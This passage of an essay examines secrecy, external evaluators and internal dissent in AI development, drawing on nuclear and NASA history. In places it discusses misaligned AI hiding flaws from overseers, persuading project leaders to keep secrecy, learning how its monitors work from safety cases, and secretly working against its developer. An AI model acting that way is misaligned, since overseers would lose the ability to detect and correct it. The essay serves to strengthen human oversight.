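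Other people at Oak Ridge may have known more than Feynman's story suggests. Callihan (1985), a scientist who had worked on this hazard there, wrote in a letter titled *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* that he was confident the designers of the gaseous diffusion plant had recognised it early. He was writing to give that plant's operators credit, and the plant handled uranium mainly as a gas, so both accounts could be right.

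Feynman had another example, which he thought showed that secrecy also slowed the work. Army technicians at Los Alamos ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months. That was nine times the earlier rate, but the group had also just changed leaders, and the previous one had neglected it. The technicians also found ways to run several problems at once, which they might not have done without understanding the work.

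### Who learned the secret

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, according to the Department of Energy. Neither knew about the other, and Hall's material helped confirm what Fuchs had supplied. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts four spies among its wartime staff. One of them, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019.

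The historian John Earl Haynes says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* that the stolen information spared the Soviet Union the dead ends the Americans had pursued. He thinks it would have built a bomb anyway, but more slowly and at much greater cost. Oppenheimer's openness may have let the spies learn things they did not need for their work. But Fuchs was a senior theorist working on the plutonium bomb, and he would have known much of its design even under stricter compartments. Nobody can know how much less would have leaked under Groves's preferred rules, or how much longer the project would have taken to build the bomb.

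The secrecy worked better against Congress. Wellerstein writes that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could cut their funding or force a public debate, whereas Germany probably could not stop them even if it found out. In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel threatened to fight the budget and air the rumours he had heard unless officials told him what the money was for. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused, and Engel eventually backed down.

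Experts could also work out the secret. In early 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had deduced what was going on.

The Oak Ridge case is good evidence that compartments can hide a danger from everyone who could prevent it. It is weaker evidence about how many people should examine an AI model. The physicists could calculate a safe quantity of uranium once they had the facts, but nobody can yet calculate whether a model is aligned, so an AI project has a greater need for people who disagree with each other.

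### The argument for closure

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, argues for strict secrecy towards the outside world. He wrote it in 2017, and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it five years later. One of his six dimensions is "research closure", which means preventing the project's technical ideas from leaking. Making a powerful model safe takes time, which a project has only while it is ahead. If its ideas leak, a less careful project can catch up without doing the same research, and the careful one must then either skip safety work or let the other finish first.

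A project might be nine months ahead of its rival and need six months to fix a dangerous model. If a leaked idea saves the rival four months, the project's lead shrinks to five months, one month less than the fix requires.

This argument assumes that the leading project is the more careful one and would use its lead for safety. If a reckless project is ahead, closure protects its lead too. In 2017, MIRI listed the conditions for an adequate project, including closure, trustworthy command and heavy investment in alignment, and said it did not believe any existing project met them all. The case for closure is therefore strongest for a kind of project that MIRI believed did not exist. An inadequate project might still be safer than its rivals, but it would need to show this to somebody outside, and closure makes that harder.

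Closure also fails if researchers resign and use what they know to start a rival company.

### The argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) why he no longer thinks openness would make the race to AGI worse. He expects that, by default, a company that builds AGI will hide it for months while using it to build still more capable systems, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a government order to stop.

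Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and would hesitate to bring in experts because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo distinguishes flaws that an AI system tries to hide from those it does not. When the system is more capable than its overseers, a single hidden flaw could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If the AI did turn out to be aligned, the same few people would have extraordinary power.

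He also expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever the project announces, and Chinese intelligence to learn what is happening despite the secrecy. The secrecy would then mainly keep the American public uninformed, much as the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress even though the Soviets knew about it.

Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's AI reaches a set score, the company should publish its best internal results, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and post a safety case for public comment. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He does not want model weights to be published. He thinks his proposal would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, though he is less sure of the particular policies than of the danger.

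Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally for several weeks before announcing the model in April 2026. That is shorter than his range, but a company that wants customers has a reason to announce a model promptly. It might keep a model secret for longer if the model were worth more as a secret research workforce than as a product.

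Thousands of outsiders might find more errors than insiders would, even if each outsider knew much less. If 10,000 independent researchers each had a one in 1,000 chance of noticing a flaw, at least one of them would almost certainly find it. But they would also need the right kind of access. If the flaw showed only in the training data and they could only chat with the model, all 10,000 would miss it.

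The claim that rivals will find out anyway is most plausible when the rival is a state with a large intelligence service. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that American companies probably cannot spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could speed up competitors that would otherwise have stayed behind. Someone replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the public can dismiss their claims as hype.

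The answer also depends on the project's security. If spies can easily get in, secrecy deprives the project of outside criticism and brings little benefit. If the project reaches the highest security level, secrecy does protect its lead, which strengthens Yudkowsky's argument. Strong security would also make it easier to hide an abuse of power.

If people checked for misuse by outside researchers by reading a random 0.1% of conversations, someone who had 100 harmful conversations would have less than a 10% chance of anyone reading even one of them. Software would have to pick out the suspicious conversations, which is hard because legitimate safety tests can look just like attacks.

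### Would publicity spread power?

Another reader objected that publicity would do little about the concentration of power, because whoever decides a superintelligence's goals has the power whether or not the public is watching. If the developers told everyone, the president might take over the project. The developers could try to let humanity decide the goals, but nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of billions of people.

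This is a good objection to treating publicity as a complete solution, but Kokotajlo claims less than that. He accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions. He expects more people to take part in the debate and thinks an extreme seizure of power would become less likely if society knew what was happening. That is reasonable where somebody can act on the information. For example, Congress needs to know what a budget pays for to decide whether to cut it, and engineers need to know about a secret loyalty to refuse to install it. If AI has replaced the engineers and the president controls the project, people may learn what is happening but be unable to stop it.

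A third reader noted that a misaligned AI would also benefit from secrecy, and might persuade the project's leaders to maintain that secrecy. The project should therefore decide what to disclose before it starts asking the model for advice.

### What to publish, share or keep secret

Neither argument applies equally to every kind of information. The United States learned this after the war, when Groves asked Oppenheimer for a system to decide what to release. According to Wellerstein, the request led to a committee of leading scientists, who distinguished degrees of danger in their November 1945 report. An AI project could make similar distinctions from the start.

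| Information | Who gains from disclosure | Who could misuse it | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Researchers and companies that want to study or adapt the model | Criminals and states that remove its safeguards | Silence, with monitored use for outsiders |
| Algorithmic secrets | Other developers, and everyone if the idea improves safety | Less careful projects and rival states | Silence for most ideas; publication of safety methods |
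| Capability results | Governments, and people who must defend against the model | Rivals deciding what to copy | Publication, with early warning for defenders |
| Safety cases | Researchers who can find mistakes, and people who bear the risk | Attackers, and future models that learn how to avoid detection | Publication of the argument; cleared access to sensitive details |
| Incidents | Victims, and developers with the same weakness | Attackers who copy the method before anyone fixes it | Immediate private warnings, then publication |
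| Goals given to models | Everyone the model affects | People looking for ways around the rules | Publication, including for internal models |

**Weights and algorithmic secrets.** Nobody can take back published weights. Safety methods are harder to classify than the table suggests. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but it also made chatbots far more useful and so easier to sell. A project should therefore consider how much a method would speed up a rival as well as its intended purpose.

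Rivals can learn from a capability test score that something is possible, but usually not how to do it. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in software, but still published a long report on the model's abilities and risks. This let the company warn people about a dangerous capability without giving everyone the model. However, companies outside the selected group had to defend themselves without it.

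Google saw no need to announce its model's break-ins because they had done no damage, but a harmless incident can still reveal a dangerous fault. Promptly warning every developer that used Irregular would have let them check their own tests, whether or not the public was told.

Developers already publish some of the goals they give their models. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. But Anthropic says the constitution covers its mainstream, general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Those exceptions matter because a secret loyalty would probably be in a model that the public never uses. If a military model's instructions have to stay secret, the project could publish a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An inspector with clearance could then check that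 operators were still using the version that overseers had approved.

Readers of a safety case need enough evidence to find flaws in its argument, but some of that evidence might help a thief or teach a future model how its monitors work. The project could publish the reasoning, show the rest to people with clearance, and keep the document out of training data. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

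Giving an AI project's best-informed critics cleared access could silence them. In February 1942, the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed political petitions. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, overruled it. He argued that it could be safer to bring such scientists into the project, where an oath of secrecy would keep them quiet. He could imagine eventually doing this with almost every physicist in the country who knew the subject. Any agreement that gives a critic access to an AI project should therefore name people outside it, such as a committee of Congress, whom the critic may tell about a danger without permission from the project's leaders.

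## Bringing in informed critics from outside

An external critic is a person or body outside the project's chain of command with the access and skill to find its mistakes. The right to warn Congress is little use to critics who haven't seen enough of the project to find a danger. Since September 2026, AI developers and their critics have argued mostly about how much external critics may see and how much they may publish.

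### What a critic needs

A useful critic has access to the relevant evidence and the expertise to understand it. Different dangers require different specialists. Someone who knows how models cheat on tests may know nothing about growing viruses, and neither kind of knowledge helps much in judging whether a night shift follows its procedures.

Lack of time can ruin a review without anyone outside noticing. Suppose six reviewers want to read 50,000 records of what a model did, at two minutes each. They would need about seven weeks. If the project gives them one week, they can read only 14%. They could have an AI read the rest, but then they would depend on its judgement.

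Critics must be able to publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing money or damaging their careers. A reviewer may worry about losing the fee, the next invitation or a possible job at the company. Critics also need the freedom to report what they found and what they could not check, because readers may otherwise assume that they checked everything.

### Six levels of access

Each level in this table includes the access in the rows above it.

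| What the critic can see | Errors this can reveal | Errors that may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Conclusions that do not follow from the stated evidence | Evidence that the project left out |
| The model as customers use it | Harmful answers and ways around the safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards usually block |
| The model without its safeguards | Dangerous abilities that a thief or insider could use | Good behaviour that appears only in tests |
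| Its reasoning records, the steps it writes before answering | Cheating, and signs that the model noticed a test | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Internal documents, training data and earlier versions | Training that rewarded cheating; incidents missing from reports | Rules that staff ignore; doubts that nobody wrote down |
| Staff, in private | Ignored rules and unrecorded doubts | Problems that nobody in the project has noticed |

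A careful reader can find many weaknesses in a safety argument from the documents alone. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had some unpublished material too, but many of its objections were to the argument itself. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

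Deeper access helps outsiders test safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI had given the testers versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors. This access let the testers see why an attack had failed and adjust it, which an ordinary customer could not do.

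Testing only the finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also interfere with the training of its successor before any public release. Other dangers depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

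Documents that staff wrote before they expected outside review are particularly valuable evidence, because staff did not write them to impress a reviewer. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

But critics who spend months inside a project may absorb its assumptions, which is another reason to publish the reasoning of its safety cases.

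### Criticism inside a secret project

A security clearance lets a critic read secrets, but whoever grants it can usually revoke it. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, the committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954, the commission voted to revoke his clearance. The charges against him included that opposition and old ties to Communists. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death. An AI project's leaders should need the agreement of someone who does not answer to them before they can revoke a critic's clearance.

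The United States already has a standing group of critics with security clearances. JASON, founded in 1960, consists of a few dozen scientists, most of them university professors, who spend part of each summer studying technical questions for defence, intelligence and energy agencies. They have careers elsewhere and choose their own new members. In 2002, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted to add people it had selected. JASON refused and DARPA stopped sponsoring it, but another Pentagon office took over. When the Pentagon ended JASON's contract in 2019, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons became its sponsor. JASON has survived disputes with individual sponsors partly because it works for several agencies.

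JASON has also shown how to divide a report between secret and public parts. The weapons laboratories had estimated how long the plutonium cores of American warheads would last before ageing made them unreliable. JASON checked this work in 2006 and concluded that most types would last at least 100 years. The full report stayed secret, but an unclassified summary gave the conclusion and the main reasons for it. Members of Congress could therefore use the summary in debating whether the country needed new warheads.

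An AI project could let critics with security clearance work in a secure review room inside its building. They would leave their phones outside and use the project's computers, and a security officer would check any notes they wanted to take away. The officer should work from a short written list of what to remove, such as passwords and unpublished training methods. The list should not include information that is merely embarrassing to the project.

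Critics and security officers will still disagree about some passages, because the same fact can both reveal a training secret and explain a danger. The US government has an appeals panel for disputes over classified documents, with members from several departments. It can order an agency to release a document unless the president overrules it. An AI project could have a similar but smaller panel, with a deadline for decisions so that disputes over redactions are settled while the model is still in use.

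### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two teams that search separately can estimate how much both of them have missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of the next catch has marks. Software engineers have applied the method to faults in programs.

Suppose that a project's staff find 24 flaws in a safety case. Outsiders who have not seen the staff's list find 20, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The outsiders therefore found half of the staff's 24 flaws. If they found half of all the flaws, and they found 20, the total is about 40:

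24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together, the teams found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different flaws, so about 8 remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true number unseen anywhere from 0 to about 16.

The method assumes that the outsiders are no more likely to find a flaw the staff found than one the staff missed. This is false if the teams think alike, because they will tend to notice the same flaws and overlook the same ones. If 16 flaws had been on both lists, the formula would have given a total of 30. The teams would have found 28 flaws instead of 32, but would have estimated that just 2 were left.

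Some flaws may also be invisible to both teams. If the safety case had another 30 flaws that all followed from an assumption the teams shared, neither list would have changed and the estimate would still have been 40.

The estimate can be too high if the teams look in different places. For example, if one examines security and the other alignment, their lists will hardly overlap. It is better for both to examine the same areas with different methods and backgrounds. Even then, the project should treat the result as a rough minimum, and give more weight to a single fatal flaw than to a dozen trivial ones.

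### Two calculations from the nuclear programme

The American nuclear programme had to rely on calculations that very few people could check. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley, where Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might fuse more nuclei until the reaction spread around the world.

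Hans Bethe examined the idea and soon concluded that it was extremely unlikely. Hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They found that losses exceeded gains at any temperature, but still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

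All these physicists were part of the bomb programme, and almost none of the people they might have killed knew that anyone had asked the question. Even so, the internal check worked. Teller raised an alarming possibility, Bethe challenged it, and they got the right answer despite the secrecy.

The programme got a different calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute little. Fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fused and made the blast much bigger. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's 23 crew members died that September.

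Neither case proves that outsiders would have done better. Outside physicists might have made the same assumption about lithium-7, and few of them had the data to test it. But an outsider could have asked whether anyone had measured the reaction at the energies in a hydrogen bomb. A second team that had learned the assumption from the first would have had little reason to ask.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

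On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, external critics who work inside the developer with continuing access to models and staff. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the accord does not include a method for conducting the reviews.

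Evaluators had already published their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, developers would give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, and prompt contact with company boards. Evaluators would control their own reports, apart from time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. They would have no other significant business with the developer, which could not punish them with lawsuits. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; Kokotajlo, who opposes secret development; and Jeremie Harris, who wants a project with tight security.

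Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had started work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety evidence could help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators will see it and publish their conclusions instead. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest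 tier, and six of its staff have company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment, a process for resolving disputes, and "cool off" periods to deal with conflicts of interest. The terms vary a great deal:

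| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Lowest tier; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected models and pre-approved staff |
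| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Several critics said OpenAI had not kept its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they had less access than an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams. The magazine has an interest in the matter because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that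 it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

The rules about staff seem especially restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A worried engineer with no documents may therefore be unable to get a warning into the report, and may be afraid to try.

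The new arrangements had produced few results by early December. The most substantial was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they must take on trust, as JASON's readers also have to do, although JASON has had decades to earn that trust.

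METR had already carried out a broader review without working permanently inside a company. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which unpublished information could go into the public one. Repeating such a review regularly would help catch problems in models that a developer never releases.

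State legislators have taken up audits as well. Illinois' SB 315 deals with independent audits of the largest developers. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A legal duty to accept an audit is more reliable than a voluntary promise, because a developer can abandon a promise when the auditor finds something serious. But state laws would probably not bind a project that the federal government ran itself.

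Government institutes would have a similar difficulty. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, is part of the Commerce Department, so if the president controlled the project, he would also control its official critic. An ally's institute, such as Britain's, would be more independent, but it could see only what the Americans chose to show it.

### Objections to letting outsiders in

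**Outsiders may leak secrets.** Developers worry that evaluators will take ideas to rivals, and evaluators' computers give spies another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

Adding six equally trustworthy evaluators to 200 employees who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking would raise the chance of a leak only from 18.1% to 18.6%. A good review is worth that small increase in risk, provided that the evaluators work on the project's own computers and pass the same vetting as its staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR also separates its embedded team from its other staff.

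Some precautions against leaks would weaken the review. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work. This might be reasonable in a computer room, but it would ruin a confidential interview.

**The developer may capture its critics.** Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. An evaluator in that position could lose its other business with the developer, as well as the evaluation contract, if its findings are unwelcome.

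Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many non-profit evaluators also depend on donors and staff with close links to the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he criticises AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

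These links don't show that any particular finding is wrong. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed with the company's conclusion in that review, so it did not have to tell Anthropic to delay a valuable product. Even evaluators who take no money from a developer need it to invite them back. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that fear of discouraging such invitations influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack.

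Pressure on employees can also cut evaluators off from information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

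A state-scale project could reduce these pressures by giving its critics a fixed term and a budget that its leaders cannot cut. The critics should agree not to work for the project for some years afterwards, and someone outside it should choose them. Congress could do this for a government project. Private developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the critics.

**There are too few experts.** If five developers each took in three teams of six, they would need 90 evaluators. Only a handful of small organisations do this work now, and companies want to stop people from evaluating two developers at once. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect both, much as Irregular's mistake affected several developers.

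A project can make better use of scarce specialists by asking them to check the few claims its safety case depends on most. It can also start training and vetting reviewers years before it needs them, and bring in people from aviation or weapons testing to examine its procedures. University researchers could visit for a few months each year, as JASON's members do, and keep the independence that a permanent job elsewhere gives them.

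**A favourable review may offer little more than reassurance.** Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If reviewers would detect such a flaw 80% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to just under 5%. If they would detect it only 10% of the time, it falls to about 18%. Both reviews could have the same headline finding, but the second provides almost no evidence of safety.

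Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will check the claims that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developer and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. Because the claims are specific, readers can see what the evaluators tested and what they left out.

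A project can plant flaws to test its evaluators as well as its approvers. If the evaluators find only one in ten, the project should give them more time or better access, or replace them, before relying on their approval.

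## Internal reporting, audit and dissent

Outside evaluators see only the parts of a project they have agreed to study, so the first person to notice a dangerous change in a model will usually be an engineer who works with it every day. The engineer's warning must then reach someone who can act on it. The warning can fail if nobody recognises the danger, or if managers soften the message on its way up or overrule it. If they also punish the engineer, colleagues will be less likely to speak up next time.

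### Noticing a danger and reporting it quickly

Staff can miss a danger because nobody told them to look for it. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list or "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

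In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to test its models at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic's was to test at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 36-fold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's policy would produce five test reports and Google DeepMind's would produce two.

Some dangers are too urgent for a scheduled report. The US government has had a system called CRITIC for urgent national security warnings since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under the procedure described in 1979, any official could write a warning, and the National Security Agency (NSA) then sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent messages. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a warning in under ten minutes.

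Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version for AI that contractors could use too. Warnings would go to the president, the board, and the project's auditors and risk monitors. Sending them to all of these people at the same time may matter even more than speed. If a warning instead has to pass through five managers, each with an 80% chance of passing it on intact, it reaches the top intact only about a third of the time.

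Only the NSA could transmit a CRITIC message, however, and it is part of the Defense Department, so a warning that the president was misusing the model would pass through people who answer to him. A congressional committee should receive a copy by a separate route. Fast delivery also does not make recipients more likely to believe the warning.

### How NASA lost two warnings

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, had warned about the seals that failed on *Challenger*. In July 1985, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to his managers that a failure could kill a crew. On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast before the launch, he and his colleagues advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any previous flight.

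Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence, because seals had also been damaged on a flight launched at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. One of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers then approved the launch without giving Boisjoly and the other engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it.

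Marshall's managers did not mention the argument to the officials who made the final launch decision, and nobody had invited a safety officer to the call. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had also presented their evidence poorly. They showed only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without seal damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be about one in 300. NASA and Thiokol already had this information, and a reviewer with no stake in the launch date might have thought to put it together.

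During the launch of NASA's space shuttle *Columbia* on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage, and three separate requests went out. The chair of the mission's management team asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody, and ended the effort. The engineers had to show that there was a problem before they could get the pictures they needed as evidence.

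Their doubts also became less prominent as the analysis passed up the hierarchy. One slide's title suggested that the test data were on the cautious side, but its last lines noted that the foam was about 640 times the size of the test pieces. Senior managers heard an oral summary that left out most of the uncertainty. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he was unwilling to bypass his superiors. *Columbia* broke up on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

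Anyone at NASA could object in principle, and posters told staff to speak up if something was not safe. But the shuttle programme's managers controlled the schedule, the budget and exceptions to technical requirements. The accident board recommended that a separate technical authority with its own funding decide on exceptions instead. Managers may receive many mistaken warnings before a launch, and they lack the hindsight that lets investigators identify the correct one after a disaster. This is a good reason to have the warnings assessed by someone other than the manager whose schedule would slip.

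### How the Navy divided authority

The *Columbia* investigators thought NASA could learn from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst and flooded the engine room, though some later analysts blame an electrical failure. *Thresher* had gone to sea even though a shipyard had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found 14% below standard, which implied about 400 bad joints in total.

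SUBSAFE divides authority between three groups. A programme manager looks after cost and schedule, but can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. A safety and quality office checks that shipyards have met the requirements. It requires evidence that someone else can verify, such as a test record, not an engineer's word. Audit teams inspect both the submarines and the organisations that build and repair them.

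Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the following 60 years it lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. The Navy had postponed the work needed to certify *Scorpion* under SUBSAFE, and it has never lost a certified submarine.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost 20 submarines in those 60 years. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's benefit, because many of the early losses were of primitive vessels. In the roughly 18 years from the end of the Second World War to the loss of *Thresher*, the Navy lost three submarines, including *Thresher* itself. That rate would imply ten losses over 60 years. The Navy actually lost only one, although better designs probably explain part of the difference.

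An AI project could copy this division of authority straight away. The research director would choose only among training plans that a technical authority had accepted, and a third group would check the test records. SUBSAFE's standard of evidence is harder to copy, because the programme deals only with keeping water out of a submarine and recovering if water gets in, and engineers know far more about testing for those than about testing for alignment.

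The Navy's separate reactor programme expects its managers to find the arguments against a proposal themselves if nobody disagrees with it. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for more than three decades, also had representatives at shipyards and contractors report directly to him. Harris and Harris's proposal that overseers talk directly to researchers would work in much the same way. The overseers should choose many of the researchers at random, because if they met only those who had asked to, managers could easily work out who had complained.

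### A formal way to disagree

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes between channels that only report a disagreement to leaders and those that must try to resolve it, because someone who listens to a warning may still do nothing about it. The State Department's Dissent Channel is of the first kind. In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the American embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read their message, but Kabul fell a month later with the evacuation still in disarray.

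The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a process for resolving what it calls differing professional opinions:

1. An employee writes down the disagreement and explains what could go wrong.
2. Managers appoint a panel of three people, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can suggest members.
3. The panel interviews the people involved, studies the evidence and makes a recommendation.
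4. A senior manager makes a decision and explains it in writing.
5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to a higher official.

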